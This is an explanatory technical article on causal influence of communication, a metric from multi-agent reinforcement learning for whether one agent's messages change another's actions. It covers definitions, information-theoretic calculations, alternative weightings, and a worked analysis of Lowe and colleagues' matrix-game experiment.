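# Causal influence of communication: measuring whether agents listen

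## Messages, policies and what it means to listen

Causal influence of communication (CIC) measures how much one artificial agent's messages change what another agent does. It comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns, by trial and error, to collect more reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for causally influencing one another. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, wanted a way to find out whether agents were communicating at all, and took the term from Jaques and colleagues. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), credits both groups with introducing the measure independently.

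Two agents that are given a channel and a handful of symbols with no agreed meanings will exchange symbols if they are trained for long enough. An observer who reads the transcript may notice that one agent sends symbol 3 whenever it is about to turn left. This pattern doesn't show that the other agent is listening, because that agent may behave exactly as it would have if symbol 3 had never arrived. Researchers now also study whether messages between language models change the receiver's behavior, and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses causal influence of communication (CIC) by name to do so.

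### A speaker, a listener and three landmarks

In a task from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), for example, three landmarks of different colors stand on a plane, and one of them is the target. The speaker agent observes the target's color and can send a symbol at each step. The listener agent can see the landmarks and move, but it cannot observe which one is the target. The pair earns more reward the closer the listener gets to the target.

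An agent's observation is what it can sense at a given step. The speaker observes the target color, and the listener observes the positions and colors of the landmarks. Moving is an environment action because it changes the state of the world and so directly affects reward. A message changes only the other agent's inputs at the next step. Each agent acts by a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to every available action based on what the agent has observed, including any message it has received. Training adjusts the policies to raise reward, without separately training the agents to associate symbol 1 with red.

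Lowe and colleagues study what economists call cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing to send. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add two further properties from the economic literature: a message does not commit the speaker to any course of action, and nothing ties what an agent sends to what it does, so it can lie. This is harmless in the landmark task, since both agents want the same thing. Where interests diverge, a speaker may send whatever raises its own reward, which gives the listener good reason to stop paying attention. Jaques and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's classic result in economic theory that two parties communicate less information as their common interest shrinks.

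Common interest does not guarantee communication either. With several standard training methods, the listener in the landmark task learned to ignore the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks. With one of those methods, the speaker repeated the same symbol. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains how a pair can get stuck like this. The listener loses nothing by ignoring random symbols, and the speaker gains nothing by sending better ones while the listener ignores them. Making the symbols slightly informative may not help. If one fixed behavior is better than all others in the absence of messages, the listener should stick to it as long as the messages remain close enough to random.

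### Why reward and transcripts left the question open

Total failure of this sort is visible because the listener misses the target. The channel may also not matter when the agents do well or the messages look meaningful, and this is harder to detect. The methods researchers commonly used in 2019 were poorly suited to detecting it. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the metrics then in use and found that most papers reported an increase in reward or task success after adding a channel. Many also plotted which messages the speaker sent in which situations.

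In a referential game, where a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener has to pick it out, task success is an adequate measure of communication because the agents do nothing except send and receive signals. Once agents can also act on the world, reward is a less precise measure. One training algorithm may beat another because its agents move better, even if they communicate equally well. Plots of symbols against situations are also limited, because they cover only the speaker. The symbols can match the situations perfectly even when the listener ignores every symbol.

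Lowe and colleagues found only one existing metric designed to detect an effect on the listener. This metric, instantaneous coordination, relates one agent's messages to the other agent's next action but pools all situations together. Transcripts can also mislead because agents may convey information by means other than the symbols they send. Lazaridou and Baroni report studies in which agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, whatever symbols they sent.

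### Positive signaling and positive listening

To clarify what the various metrics measure, Lowe and colleagues identify two prerequisites for communication. The first, positive signaling, requires one agent to produce a signal that correlates in some way with its observation or intended action. The second, positive listening, requires another agent to update its belief or change its behavior after observing that signal.

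The formal definition of positive signaling concerns a whole trajectory, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Let $\bar{m}$ be the sequence of messages an agent sends over the run, $\bar{o}$ its sequence of observations and $\bar{a}$ its sequence of actions. The agent exhibits positive signaling if

$$\bar{m} \not\perp \bar{o} \quad \text{or} \quad \bar{m} \not\perp \bar{a},$$

where the struck-out symbol means that the two sequences are statistically dependent: knowing one helps to predict the other.

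An agent with policy $\pi$ exhibits positive listening if another agent can generate some message $m$ for which

$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0.$$

Here $o$ is the listener's observation, $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that replaces the message, and the double bars denote a distance between expected trajectories of behavior. The definition therefore compares the listener's behavior when it receives a message with its behavior when it receives zeros. Zeros are an odd baseline, since a network may react to them merely because they are unfamiliar. Because the distance covers whole trajectories, a message that alters the listener's behavior ten steps later still counts. A message that changes only the listener's beliefs does not count, so the formal definition is narrower than the informal condition it came from.

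In another respect the definition is very broad, because a single message that makes any difference is enough to satisfy it. Lowe and colleagues concede that most agents able to communicate will satisfy both definitions to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much they do.

Either property can also occur without the other. In the landmark task, a speaker might name the target's color correctly while the listener goes to the middle whatever the message. This is signaling without listening, and Lowe and colleagues later produced a case of it with trained agents. Or the speaker might pick symbols at random while the listener goes to the red landmark whenever it receives symbol 1. The messages change what this listener does but don't help it. Positive listening means only that messages influence the listener, and that influence can be useless or harmful.

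### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Asking how much requires a unit, and CIC borrows one from information theory. Cut the landmark task down to two landmarks, so that the listener goes either left or right. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which it will be:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a).$$

The entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, if the listener is equally likely to go either way, and zero if it always goes left. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

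Now suppose that the speaker sends symbol A or symbol B, each half the time. On receiving A the listener goes left with probability 0.9, and on receiving B it goes left with probability 0.1. Someone who does not know the message faces an even chance of left or right, and so 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Someone who does know it faces a 90–10 split, whose entropy is 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mutual information between message and action, the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other:

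$$I(M;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid M).$$

A listener that went left half the time whatever symbol it received would score zero, while one that always did what the symbol indicated would score the maximum of 0.693.

There is another route to the same number. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

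The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same (*Entropy in Science of Science*, 2025). If $P$ is the listener's probabilities after symbol A (0.9 and 0.1) and $Q$ is its probabilities averaged over both symbols (0.5 and 0.5), the divergence is 0.368 nats. It is also 0.368 for symbol B, so the average over symbols is again the mutual information. The order of the distributions matters, since exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.511.

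The two routes always give the same result, but individual messages need not contribute equally to it. If the speaker sends A 80 percent of the time and the listener's policy stays the same, the averaged probability of going left becomes 0.74. Symbol A moves the listener only 0.081 nats from that average, while the rarer symbol B moves it 0.917 nats. Weighted by how often each symbol occurs, these average 0.248 nats. The mutual information has fallen by a third because the speaker has become more predictable, even though the listener responds to each symbol exactly as before. A low score can therefore result from a predictable speaker as well as from an inattentive listener.

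This arithmetic also connects the two origins of CIC. Jaques and colleagues reward a speaker with the KL divergence between the listener's policy given the message and its policy averaged over alternative messages. They prove that the expected value of this reward is the mutual information that Lowe and colleagues compute directly.

### Intervening on a message

Mutual information alone does not show causation. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) illustrates this with an ice-cream shop. Warm weather and advertising both raise sales. Warm weather also leads more people to wear shorts, which has no effect on sales. In the paper's model, the mutual information between shorts and sales is about 0.56 bits (0.39 nats), against 0.41 bits (0.28 nats) between advertising and sales. A shopkeeper who relied on these figures to choose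 how to raise sales would wrongly favor handing out shorts over advertising.

The remedy is to change the suspected cause and see what happens. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, distinguish this from ordinary statistical conditioning, which looks only at the cases in which a variable happened to take a certain value. Intervening means setting the value oneself, which cuts the variable off from whatever normally determines it. They write the intervention as $do(X = x)$. In their notation, $P(Y \mid X = x)$ describes sales on days when many people happen to wear shorts, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ describes sales on days when someone makes them wear shorts.

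Studying agents from logs can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the two-landmark example also has a lamp, visible to both agents, that shines in the target's color. The speaker sends the symbol for that color, and the listener walks to the landmark that matches the lamp. If each color comes up half the time, the mutual information between message and action in the logs is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions, even though the listener never uses the symbols. The association runs backward from the message to the lamp and then forward from the lamp to the listener's action. Pearl and his coauthors call this a back-door path, meaning a path between the supposed cause and the effect that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause.

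We can close the path by holding the lamp at red, feeding the listener each symbol in turn, and comparing its action probabilities. The probabilities are the same for every symbol, so the mutual information is zero. Filtering the logs could not replace this experiment, because the symbol for blue never occurs in them while the lamp is red, and the test needs that case.

The lamp stands for everything other than the message that can affect the listener's action. In many tasks that includes the past, since an earlier event may have shaped both the speaker's message and the listener's plans. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold fixed the listener's internal memory state and its current view of the environment. They describe this as asking a counterfactual question: what would the listener have done in this particular situation had only the message been different? In their account, a plain $do$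 intervention instead estimates the general expected effect. Lowe and colleagues did not need to account for memory in their main experiments, because each round of their games was independent of earlier rounds. For language-model agents, the past includes the conversation so far, and *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) holds both the conversation and the task input fixed when measuring a message's effect.

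This standard cannot be met with human subjects, because nobody can restore a person's state of mind and then try a different sentence. But Jaques and colleagues point out that researchers who build artificial agents know every input to the agents' networks and can store its value at each step, so no unobserved variable can act as a confounder.

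## The one-step measure: definition and calculation

Researchers can use a listener's stored inputs to replay a single moment with a different message. One-step CIC combines such replays into one number. It measures only a message's effect on the listener's next action. Eccles and colleagues later extended it to all the messages a speaker has sent so far.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Lowe and colleagues worked with matrix games. A payoff matrix lists an agent's reward for every combination of the two agents' actions. Both agents see the payoffs, exchange messages and then act at the same time. Each round is a separate game with new payoffs.

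The calculation, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 1, needs a listener with policy $\pi_L$, a speaker with policy $\pi_S$, a list of the possible messages and a number of test games $T$. For each game, the steps are:

1. Generate the game, which gives the listener an observation $o_L$ and the speaker an observation $o_S$.
2. Read off the probability of each message from the speaker's policy: $p(m) = \pi_S(m \mid o_S)$.
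3. Feed the listener every possible message in turn, leaving $o_L$ unchanged, and note its action probabilities: $p(a \mid m) = \pi_L(a \mid o_L, m)$.
4. Multiply the two to get the joint probability of each pair of message and action: $p(a,m) = p(a \mid m)\,p(m)$.
5. Add up the joint probabilities over all messages to get $p(a)$. This is the listener's message-free policy, its action probabilities averaged over the messages it could have received.
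6. Compute the mutual information between message and action, divide it by $T$ and add it to the running total.

Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, write the whole procedure as a single formula:

$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{m} \sum_{a} p_t(a,m) \ln \frac{p_t(a,m)}{p_t(a)\,p_t(m)}.$$

The subscript $t$ matters a great deal. Every probability belongs to one particular game, and the averaging over games comes last.

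A working program has to reorder the steps in the printed pseudocode slightly. The pseudocode computes $p(a)$ inside the loop over messages, but $p(a)$ depends on the joint probabilities of all the messages, including those the loop has not yet reached, so the program has to fill in the whole table of joint probabilities first. It also has to count a message with zero probability as contributing nothing, since the fraction inside the logarithm would otherwise be zero divided by zero.

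Step 3 is the intervention, because the listener receives every message whether or not the speaker would have sent it. The measure still depends on the speaker, though, because step 2 weights each replay by how likely the speaker is to send that message.

### A worked example

Take the earlier listener that goes left with probability 0.9 after symbol A and 0.1 after symbol B. If the speaker sends each symbol half the time, step 4 produces this table:

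| Message | Left | Right | $p(m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| $p(a)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

If message and action were independent, each of the four inner cells would hold 0.25. The two cells in which the listener follows the message each contribute $0.45 \ln(0.45/0.25)$, or 0.2645 nats. The other two each contribute $0.05 \ln(0.05/0.25)$, or −0.0805 nats. The sum is 0.368 nats, the same as the result calculated from entropies. If the listener behaves the same way in every game, the average over games is also 0.368 nats.

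An average score can hide variation in a listener's behavior across games. A listener that follows messages perfectly in one game out of ten and ignores them in the other nine scores 0.069 nats. So does a listener that follows each message with a probability of about 68 percent. The uneven case is realistic, since Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence rose above its own average in less than 10 percent of time steps. The spread of scores across games is therefore worth reporting along with the mean.

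### The speaker's share of the score

The mutual information fell by a third when the speaker sent A 80 percent of the time, and it falls almost to zero when that share rises to 99 percent. The averaged probability of going left is then 0.892, almost the same as the 0.9 that follows symbol A, so the same listener scores 0.017 nats instead of 0.368.

CIC therefore describes a pair of agents, not the listener alone. It measures factual rather than potential influence, a distinction that *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with an imaginary city where very few people smoke but smoking inevitably leads to lung cancer. The factual influence of smoking on cancer in that city is small because hardly anyone smokes, but its potential influence is very large.

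This complicates comparisons between agents, and between the same agents at different points in training. Mul and colleagues trained a Guide to carry out tasks in a simulated grid of rooms and to send a two-token message at each step, using a vocabulary of three tokens, which allowed nine possible messages. They then paired the Guide with a new Learner, which received the messages as extra input. On 500 validation episodes, CIC tended to fall as training went on in five of the six levels. They conclude that the Learner gradually depended less on the Guide.

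That may well be right. They also observed that the link between particular messages and particular actions weakened over the same period. But the Guide kept training alongside the Learner, and the score would also have fallen if the Guide's messages had become more predictable. Recomputing CIC with the same message weights at every stage of training would distinguish between the two explanations.

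### Why pooling the games loses information

Instantaneous coordination, which Jaques and colleagues introduced, uses the same mutual information formula but estimates the probabilities from counts over many games. The researcher counts how often each message from one agent precedes each action by the other, then divides by the number of games to get $p(a,m)$. This gives one table for all the games together, without replaying any messages.

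Suppose two kinds of game are equally common. In one, the listener should go left after A and right after B, and in the other it should do the reverse. The listener makes the right choice 90 percent of the time in both, and the speaker sends each symbol half the time. Pooled over all games, each symbol precedes left and right equally often, so instantaneous coordination is zero. CIC is 0.368 nats in each kind of game, and therefore also on average.

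The same problem arises outside communication. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an output that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs equals 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, neither is associated with the output on its own, but each determines the output once the other is known.

Jaques and colleagues' results suggest that pooling matters in practice. In agents they trained with a reward for influence, instantaneous coordination between symbols and actions was high only when they limited the count to steps with at least average influence.

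Pooling can also produce a high score for a listener that ignores its messages. In the lamp example, the 0.693 nats measured from the logs is the instantaneous coordination score. This metric is sufficient to show positive listening only if something rules out a common cause, though Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient in their summary of metrics. In their matrix games, both agents see both sets of payoffs, which could easily act as a common cause.

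### The truthful speaker

Lowe and colleagues argue against instantaneous coordination with a counterexample. In each game, each agent has two actions and the payoffs are random. The speaker always truthfully announces the action it is about to take, and the listener picks its best response, which depends on the payoffs. Averaged over games, the listener takes both actions equally often whatever the message, so instantaneous coordination is zero, apart from sampling noise, even though the listener uses the messages.

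Does CIC do any better? That depends on a detail which the example leaves open, namely how the speaker chooses its action.

Suppose first that the speaker chooses between its two actions with equal probability and then announces its choice. With independent random payoffs, the listener's best response depends on the speaker's action in half of all games. CIC is 0.693 nats in those games and zero in the rest, where the same action is best for the listener whatever the speaker does. The average is 0.347 nats, so CIC detects influence that instantaneous coordination misses.

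But a speaker trying to maximize reward will normally choose one action based on the payoffs. If the payoffs fully determine its action, they also determine its truthful message, so in any given game one message has probability 1. The message-free policy is an average over that single message, so it equals the listener's policy after receiving it. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 1, and its logarithm is zero. Algorithm 1 as printed therefore returns zero in every game, as instantaneous coordination does, even for a listener that responds perfectly to each message.

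Janzing and colleagues identified the same weakness in conditional mutual information generally. If the context determines the cause, the cause cannot vary once the context is held constant, so the measure is zero however strong the influence. They prove that conditional mutual information can underestimate causal strength, as they define it, but never overestimate it.

Trained speakers are rarely completely deterministic, since training usually rewards some randomness to encourage exploration. The message policies that Lowe and colleagues trained on two-action games had an average entropy of 1.116 nats, against a maximum of 1.386 for four messages. In games with eight actions, the average was 0.855 out of a possible 2.303. Entropy will tend to fall further as communication becomes more precise, which is a problem for a measure meant to detect communication.

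### Other ways to weight the messages

All the remedies keep step 3, in which the listener receives every message, and replace the weights from step 2.

The simplest replacement gives each message the same weight. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, argue for it using the example of a speaker that almost always says *u* and a listener that repeats whatever it hears. If *u* makes up 99 percent of the messages and *v* the rest, the mutual information is only 0.056 nats, even though the listener copies every message. Equal weights raise it to 0.693 nats. This was a practical concern for them because their own agents' message distributions were very skewed.

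Equal weights also have a flaw. Gao and colleagues point out that the score changes when some messages are duplicates. Suppose the speaker has ten symbols, nine of which affect the listener exactly as A does, while the tenth has the same effect as B. With equal weights, the listener goes left 82 percent of the time on average, and the score is 0.146 nats instead of 0.368, even though the listener is no less responsive than before.

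Channel capacity avoids this by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over messages could produce:

$$C = \max_{p(m)} I(M;A).$$

The speaker's habits do not affect capacity. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) describes capacity as a property of the channel, which here is the listener's response to messages in a given game. For the 90 percent listener, capacity is 0.368 nats however many synonyms there are, and it is reached when A and B are equally likely. Gao and colleagues prove that capacity satisfies all the conditions they set for a measure of potential influence, while equal weighting fails two of them. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to a measure of how much an agent can affect what it later senses, points to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as an established way to compute capacity.

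Janzing and colleagues considered capacity and decided against it, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is much less of a problem when a researcher can feed the listener any message. Still, a network may respond arbitrarily to a message that was very rare in training, and capacity can put a lot of weight on such a message.

Janzing and colleagues' measure compares the listener's response to the actual message with its average response to messages drawn from the pooled distribution, which is how often the speaker sends each message across all games. Shuffling the recorded messages between games approximates these draws. They compare this to handing out a vaccine at random while keeping the total number of vaccinated people the same.

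The table applies each method to the 90 percent listener. In the last column, the speaker sends one of the nine synonyms half the time and the tenth symbol the other half.

| Message weights | A sent 99% of the time in every game | Message certain in each game, 50–50 across games | A sent in every game | Nine synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own (CIC) | 0.017 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Pooled across games | 0.017 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
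| Equal | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.146 |
| Capacity | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The two middle columns compare a speaker that always sends A, which conveys nothing, with one whose message depends on the game, which may convey a great deal. CIC is zero for both. Capacity is 0.368 for both, because it depends only on how the listener would respond if the messages varied. Of the weights compared here, only the pooled ones distinguish the two speakers.

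Capacity is better for comparing listeners trained with different speakers, and pooled weights are better for testing whether a particular pair relies on its messages. A low CIC score is not enough to answer either question unless the researcher also reports how much the speaker's messages vary within a game.

Mul and colleagues ran a cruder test of potential influence by replacing the Guide's messages with their own. At the point in training when CIC was highest, they sent the Learner 500 messages, each strongly associated with a particular action. The Learner took the expected action 76 percent of the time in one level and 72 percent in another.

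### Cost and sampling

The exact calculation runs the listener's network once for every possible message in every game. This takes little computation with nine messages, but messages ten symbols long, with ten symbols to choose from, require ten billion runs per game. The computation also grows with the number of agents, since a group of $N$ agents contains $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of speaker and listener.

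Lowe and colleagues suggest drawing a small set of messages from the speaker's policy and testing only agents near the speaker. Jaques and colleagues also average over sampled alternatives. But sampling from the speaker makes the problem of skewed messages worse. If the speaker sends A 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of ten-message samples will contain only A, and the estimated influence from those samples will be zero.

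Bouchacourt and Baroni instead draw the alternative messages with equal probability. In their game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, and they exchange single symbols from a vocabulary of ten until one of them picks a tool. The effect of each message is the KL divergence between the listener's response to that message (its choice and its reply) and its average response to ten randomly drawn symbols. For agents without memory, the average effect of the first player's messages on the second was 0.066 with the channel blocked and 3.9 with it open.

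The contrast is convincing, but 3.9 is too high to be an exact value. If the average covered all ten symbols equally, the averaged probability of any response would be at least a tenth of its probability given the actual message, so the divergence could not exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.303 nats. The reported value probably exceeds this limit because ten random draws leave out the actual message about 35 percent of the time, and the divergence then has no upper limit. Always including the actual message among the alternatives would restore an upper limit.

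## An experiment in which agents signal but do not listen

Lowe and colleagues tested CIC on agents that appeared to communicate. Each agent's messages predicted its own actions, and three existing measures suggested that a language had emerged. Yet changing a message hardly ever changed what the other agent did. Through further training runs, the researchers traced the signals to the design of the agents' networks.

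### Matrix games with a channel

In the matrix games, both agents see both sets of payoffs. In each round, a randomly chosen agent sends one symbol, the other reads it and sends a symbol back, and then both act. Lowe and colleagues saw similar behavior when the agents spoke simultaneously and when only one of them spoke.

The games came in three sizes, with two, four or eight actions per agent. The channel had four, six or ten symbols respectively, always two more than the number of actions. Each agent had its own payoffs, so the two agents' interests were partly shared and partly conflicting.

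An agent's network passed the payoffs and messages through two layers and then split into three outputs: probabilities for its actions, probabilities for its messages, and an estimate of its reward. The training method, REINFORCE, makes a choice more likely if it earned more than the estimate and less likely if it earned less. The same reward adjusted both the action and message outputs. Training lasted 250,000 episodes, and most published averages cover ten runs with different random seeds.

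In a first experiment, the payoffs never changed, and the agents did not learn to communicate under any payoff matrix tested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average reward was 1.001, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to go to the same event but prefer different ones, so messages could help them coordinate. The agents coordinated without messages by settling on fixed actions, since each agent can adapt to the other's habits when the game is always the same.

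The researchers therefore drew new values for every payoff each round, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This made the other agent's next action harder to guess and meant that messages could be useful.

### Three signs of communication

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$SC = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m) \ln \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

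The calculation is the same as for instantaneous coordination, with counts pooled over many games, except that it uses the sender's own action. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero, whatever messages it sends.

Context independence asks whether each concept has a symbol of its own. It comes from *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018), where the concepts included colors and numbers. For each concept $c$ in the set $C$, the researcher finds $m^c$, the message that most strongly indicates it, and then computes

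$$CI = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_c p(m^c \mid c)\; p(c \mid m^c).$$

The first factor is high if the speaker nearly always uses that message for the concept, and the second is high if the message rarely stands for anything else. A perfect one-to-one code scores 1. Synonyms lower the score. A speaker that alternates between two symbols for left and two others for right scores 0.5, although its speaker consistency can still reach the maximum of 0.693 nats.

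Matrix games have no colors or shapes to serve as concepts, so Lowe and colleagues probably used the agent's own actions. Chance would then give scores of 1/8, 1/24 and 1/80. The scores for random messages are somewhat higher, which is consistent with this reading because picking the best message for each concept raises the score a little.

The third measure is the entropy of the message distribution. Researchers often read low entropy as a sign that a speaker uses its symbols consistently.

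All three measures separated the trained agents' messages from random ones:

| Measure | Messages | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency (nats) | Trained | 0.187 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| | Random | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Context independence | Trained | 0.408 | 0.369 | 0.182 |
| | Random | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.021 |
| Message entropy (nats) | Trained | 1.116 | 0.934 | 0.855 |
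| | Random | 1.386 | 1.789 | 2.298 |

A speaker consistency of 0.187 is moderate, roughly what a symbol would score if it correctly predicted an even choice between two actions about 80 percent of the time. Plots of the policies also looked convincing, and in one example pair, one agent clearly signaled its next action. The comparison with random messages ruled out another explanation, that the agents were using the symbols as a shared coin flip to choose their actions.

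Each agent needed to predict the other's action, which was difficult from the payoffs alone. The messages carried information about that action, but this does not show that the agents used them.

### Scrambled messages and separate networks

Lowe and colleagues then retrained the agents under three altered conditions. In the first, they scrambled the channel, so each agent sent its messages as usual but received random symbols. In the second, they left the message output at its random starting values while the rest of the network learned. In the third, they gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages. The figures below come from the last 10,000 games of training, so the scores for normal training differ slightly from those above.

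| Training condition | SC, 2×2 | SC, 4×4 | SC, 8×8 | Reward, 2×2 | Reward, 4×4 | Reward, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

Scrambling the messages made no measurable difference to speaker consistency, which was still calculated from an agent's action and the symbol it sent, not the random replacement. With scrambling, the message an agent sent could not affect the other agent, so usefulness cannot explain why messages and actions were related. Reward also barely changed, from 1.43 with normal messages to 1.42 with scrambled ones in the 2×2 games, a difference far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.08.

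Even when the agents' message output was never trained, their symbols predicted their actions about as well as before.

The shared layers explain why different symbols accompany different actions. The last shared layer turns each game into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The action output can separate points only with flat boundaries, so training pushes games in which the agent should go left to one side and games in which it should go right to the other. The message output chooses symbols by drawing its own flat boundaries through the same space. Even if these boundaries are placed at random, they tend to leave mostly "left" games on one side and mostly "right" games on the other.

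Lowe and colleagues checked this by reducing the last layer's activity to three dimensions for 100 random 2×2 games. The games grouped by the action the agent took in the shared network, but not in a separate message network.

The paper says that speaker consistency "completely disappears" with separate networks. That is nearly true of the 2×2 and 8×8 games, but in the 4×4 games consistency remained at 0.124, about a quarter of its normal value and well above the 0.008 for random messages. Sharing layers therefore accounts for most of the effect, but something else contributed in the 4×4 games. It may have been the payoffs, since both networks receive them and any message that varies with the payoffs can be correlated with an action that also does.

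### Why the listener had no use for the messages

A listener should be able to learn to exploit even an accidental signal if it predicts what the other agent will do.

To find out why this did not happen, Lowe and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict the opponent's action in the current round. Some probes used the agent's inputs and others used the last hidden layer of its policy network. The researchers compared versions of each kind with and without the opponent's message. Removing the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, which suggests that the payoffs already contained whatever the message revealed.

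This is unsurprising given the design of the game. In the landmark task, the speaker knows the target's color and the listener does not. In the matrix games, both agents see everything except each other's choices. A message can therefore give the receiver new information only if the payoffs leave the sender's choice open and the sender acts in line with its own symbol. Speaker consistency cannot show whether this happens, because it pools all games and counts a symbol as predicting an action even when anyone who knew the payoffs could have predicted the action without it.

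### Reading the CIC results

Lowe and colleagues also computed CIC directly, over 1,000 test games for each of five seeds. The last column of the table below, which is not in their paper, is the average minus the minimum.

| Game size | Symbols | Minimum CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the minimum | Average minus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% | 0.022 |
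| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% | 0.005 |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% | 0.000 |

The reported minima of CIC are puzzling. According to the paper, CIC is lowest when changing the message has no effect on the listener's action probabilities. The formula in Algorithm 1 is a mutual information, so it should be zero in that case, but the reported minima equal the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols. The averages in the two smaller games also exceed $\ln 2$ and $\ln 4$, the maximum possible mutual information with two and four actions.

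The most likely explanation is that the computation added a constant, $\ln M$ for a channel with $M$ symbols. At least two small mistakes would add it. If a program averaged the joint probabilities over messages, rather than summing them as Algorithm 1 does, $p(a)$ would be $M$ times too small and every score would rise by exactly $\ln M$. The same constant would appear if the program weighted all messages equally and used $p(a \mid m)$ instead of $p(a,m)$ inside the logarithm. This is an inference from the numbers, and it could be checked against the code that Lowe and colleagues released.

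If this is right, the averages exceed the minimum by about 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats, and these differences are the informative quantity. The paper's conclusion still holds, because it was also based on how far the averages were from the minimum. But comparing 1.408 with a CIC score from another paper would be badly misleading, because it would suggest very strong influence where there was almost none.

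The constant also makes the 2 percent margin wider than it appears. Two percent of 1.386 is 0.028 nats, which is more than the average excess. A listener that followed each of two equally likely symbols 61 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected by chance, would fall within the margin. In the 2×2 games, about one game in ten fell outside it. If those games accounted for the entire excess, their average influence would be about 0.2 nats, which is substantial when the maximum is 0.693. Messages may therefore have mattered in a minority of the smallest games.

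A predictable speaker can also produce a score near zero. If the program used the speaker's own probabilities as weights, as Algorithm 1 specifies, the small excess might partly reflect speakers that were nearly certain what to send in each game. The entropies reported above do not rule this out. For random messages in the two larger games, they fall short of $\ln 6$ and $\ln 10$ by almost exactly the amount expected from estimating entropy by counting 1,000 messages, which suggests that the researchers pooled messages across games. A speaker that sends one symbol with certainty in each game can still have a high pooled entropy, so the figure of 1.116 nats is weaker evidence of randomness within a game than it first appears.

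Pairs that trained with scrambled messages earned just as much reward, so communication did not help these agents, whatever weights the calculation uses. The narrower claim that the listener ignored its messages does depend on those weights. Repeating the calculation with equal weights, or with channel capacity, would show whether that claim holds.

Most of these agents probably were listening by the formal definition, since any difference in behavior is enough. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) proposed a more demanding definition, in which an agent listens "with sensitivity" $s$ if its response to the message it received differs from its response to at least $s$ other messages. This definition compares responses to real messages, rather than making the odd comparison with a vector of zeros. It still ignores the size of the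 differences, so a network whose probabilities shifted by a thousandth with every symbol would get the highest score.

### How far the result extends

To test whether memory would change the results, Lowe and colleagues trained agents that remembered the actions and messages of the previous five rounds. They used A2C, a related method that judges a choice by the rewards of several subsequent rounds. Speaker consistency was 0.169, 0.130 and 0.269 in the three game sizes, and 0.195, 0.127 and 0.208 with scrambled messages. With separate networks it dropped to 0.016, 0.019 and 0.000, so this time the 4×4 games followed the pattern too. The paper reports no CIC scores for these agents. The replication therefore confirms that signals can arise as a by-product, but gives less evidence about how much the listeners responded.

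The paper conjectures that the same thing could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, a common design in reinforcement learning. It does not claim that this happens often, and its games are unusually favorable to it because neither agent has private information to share.

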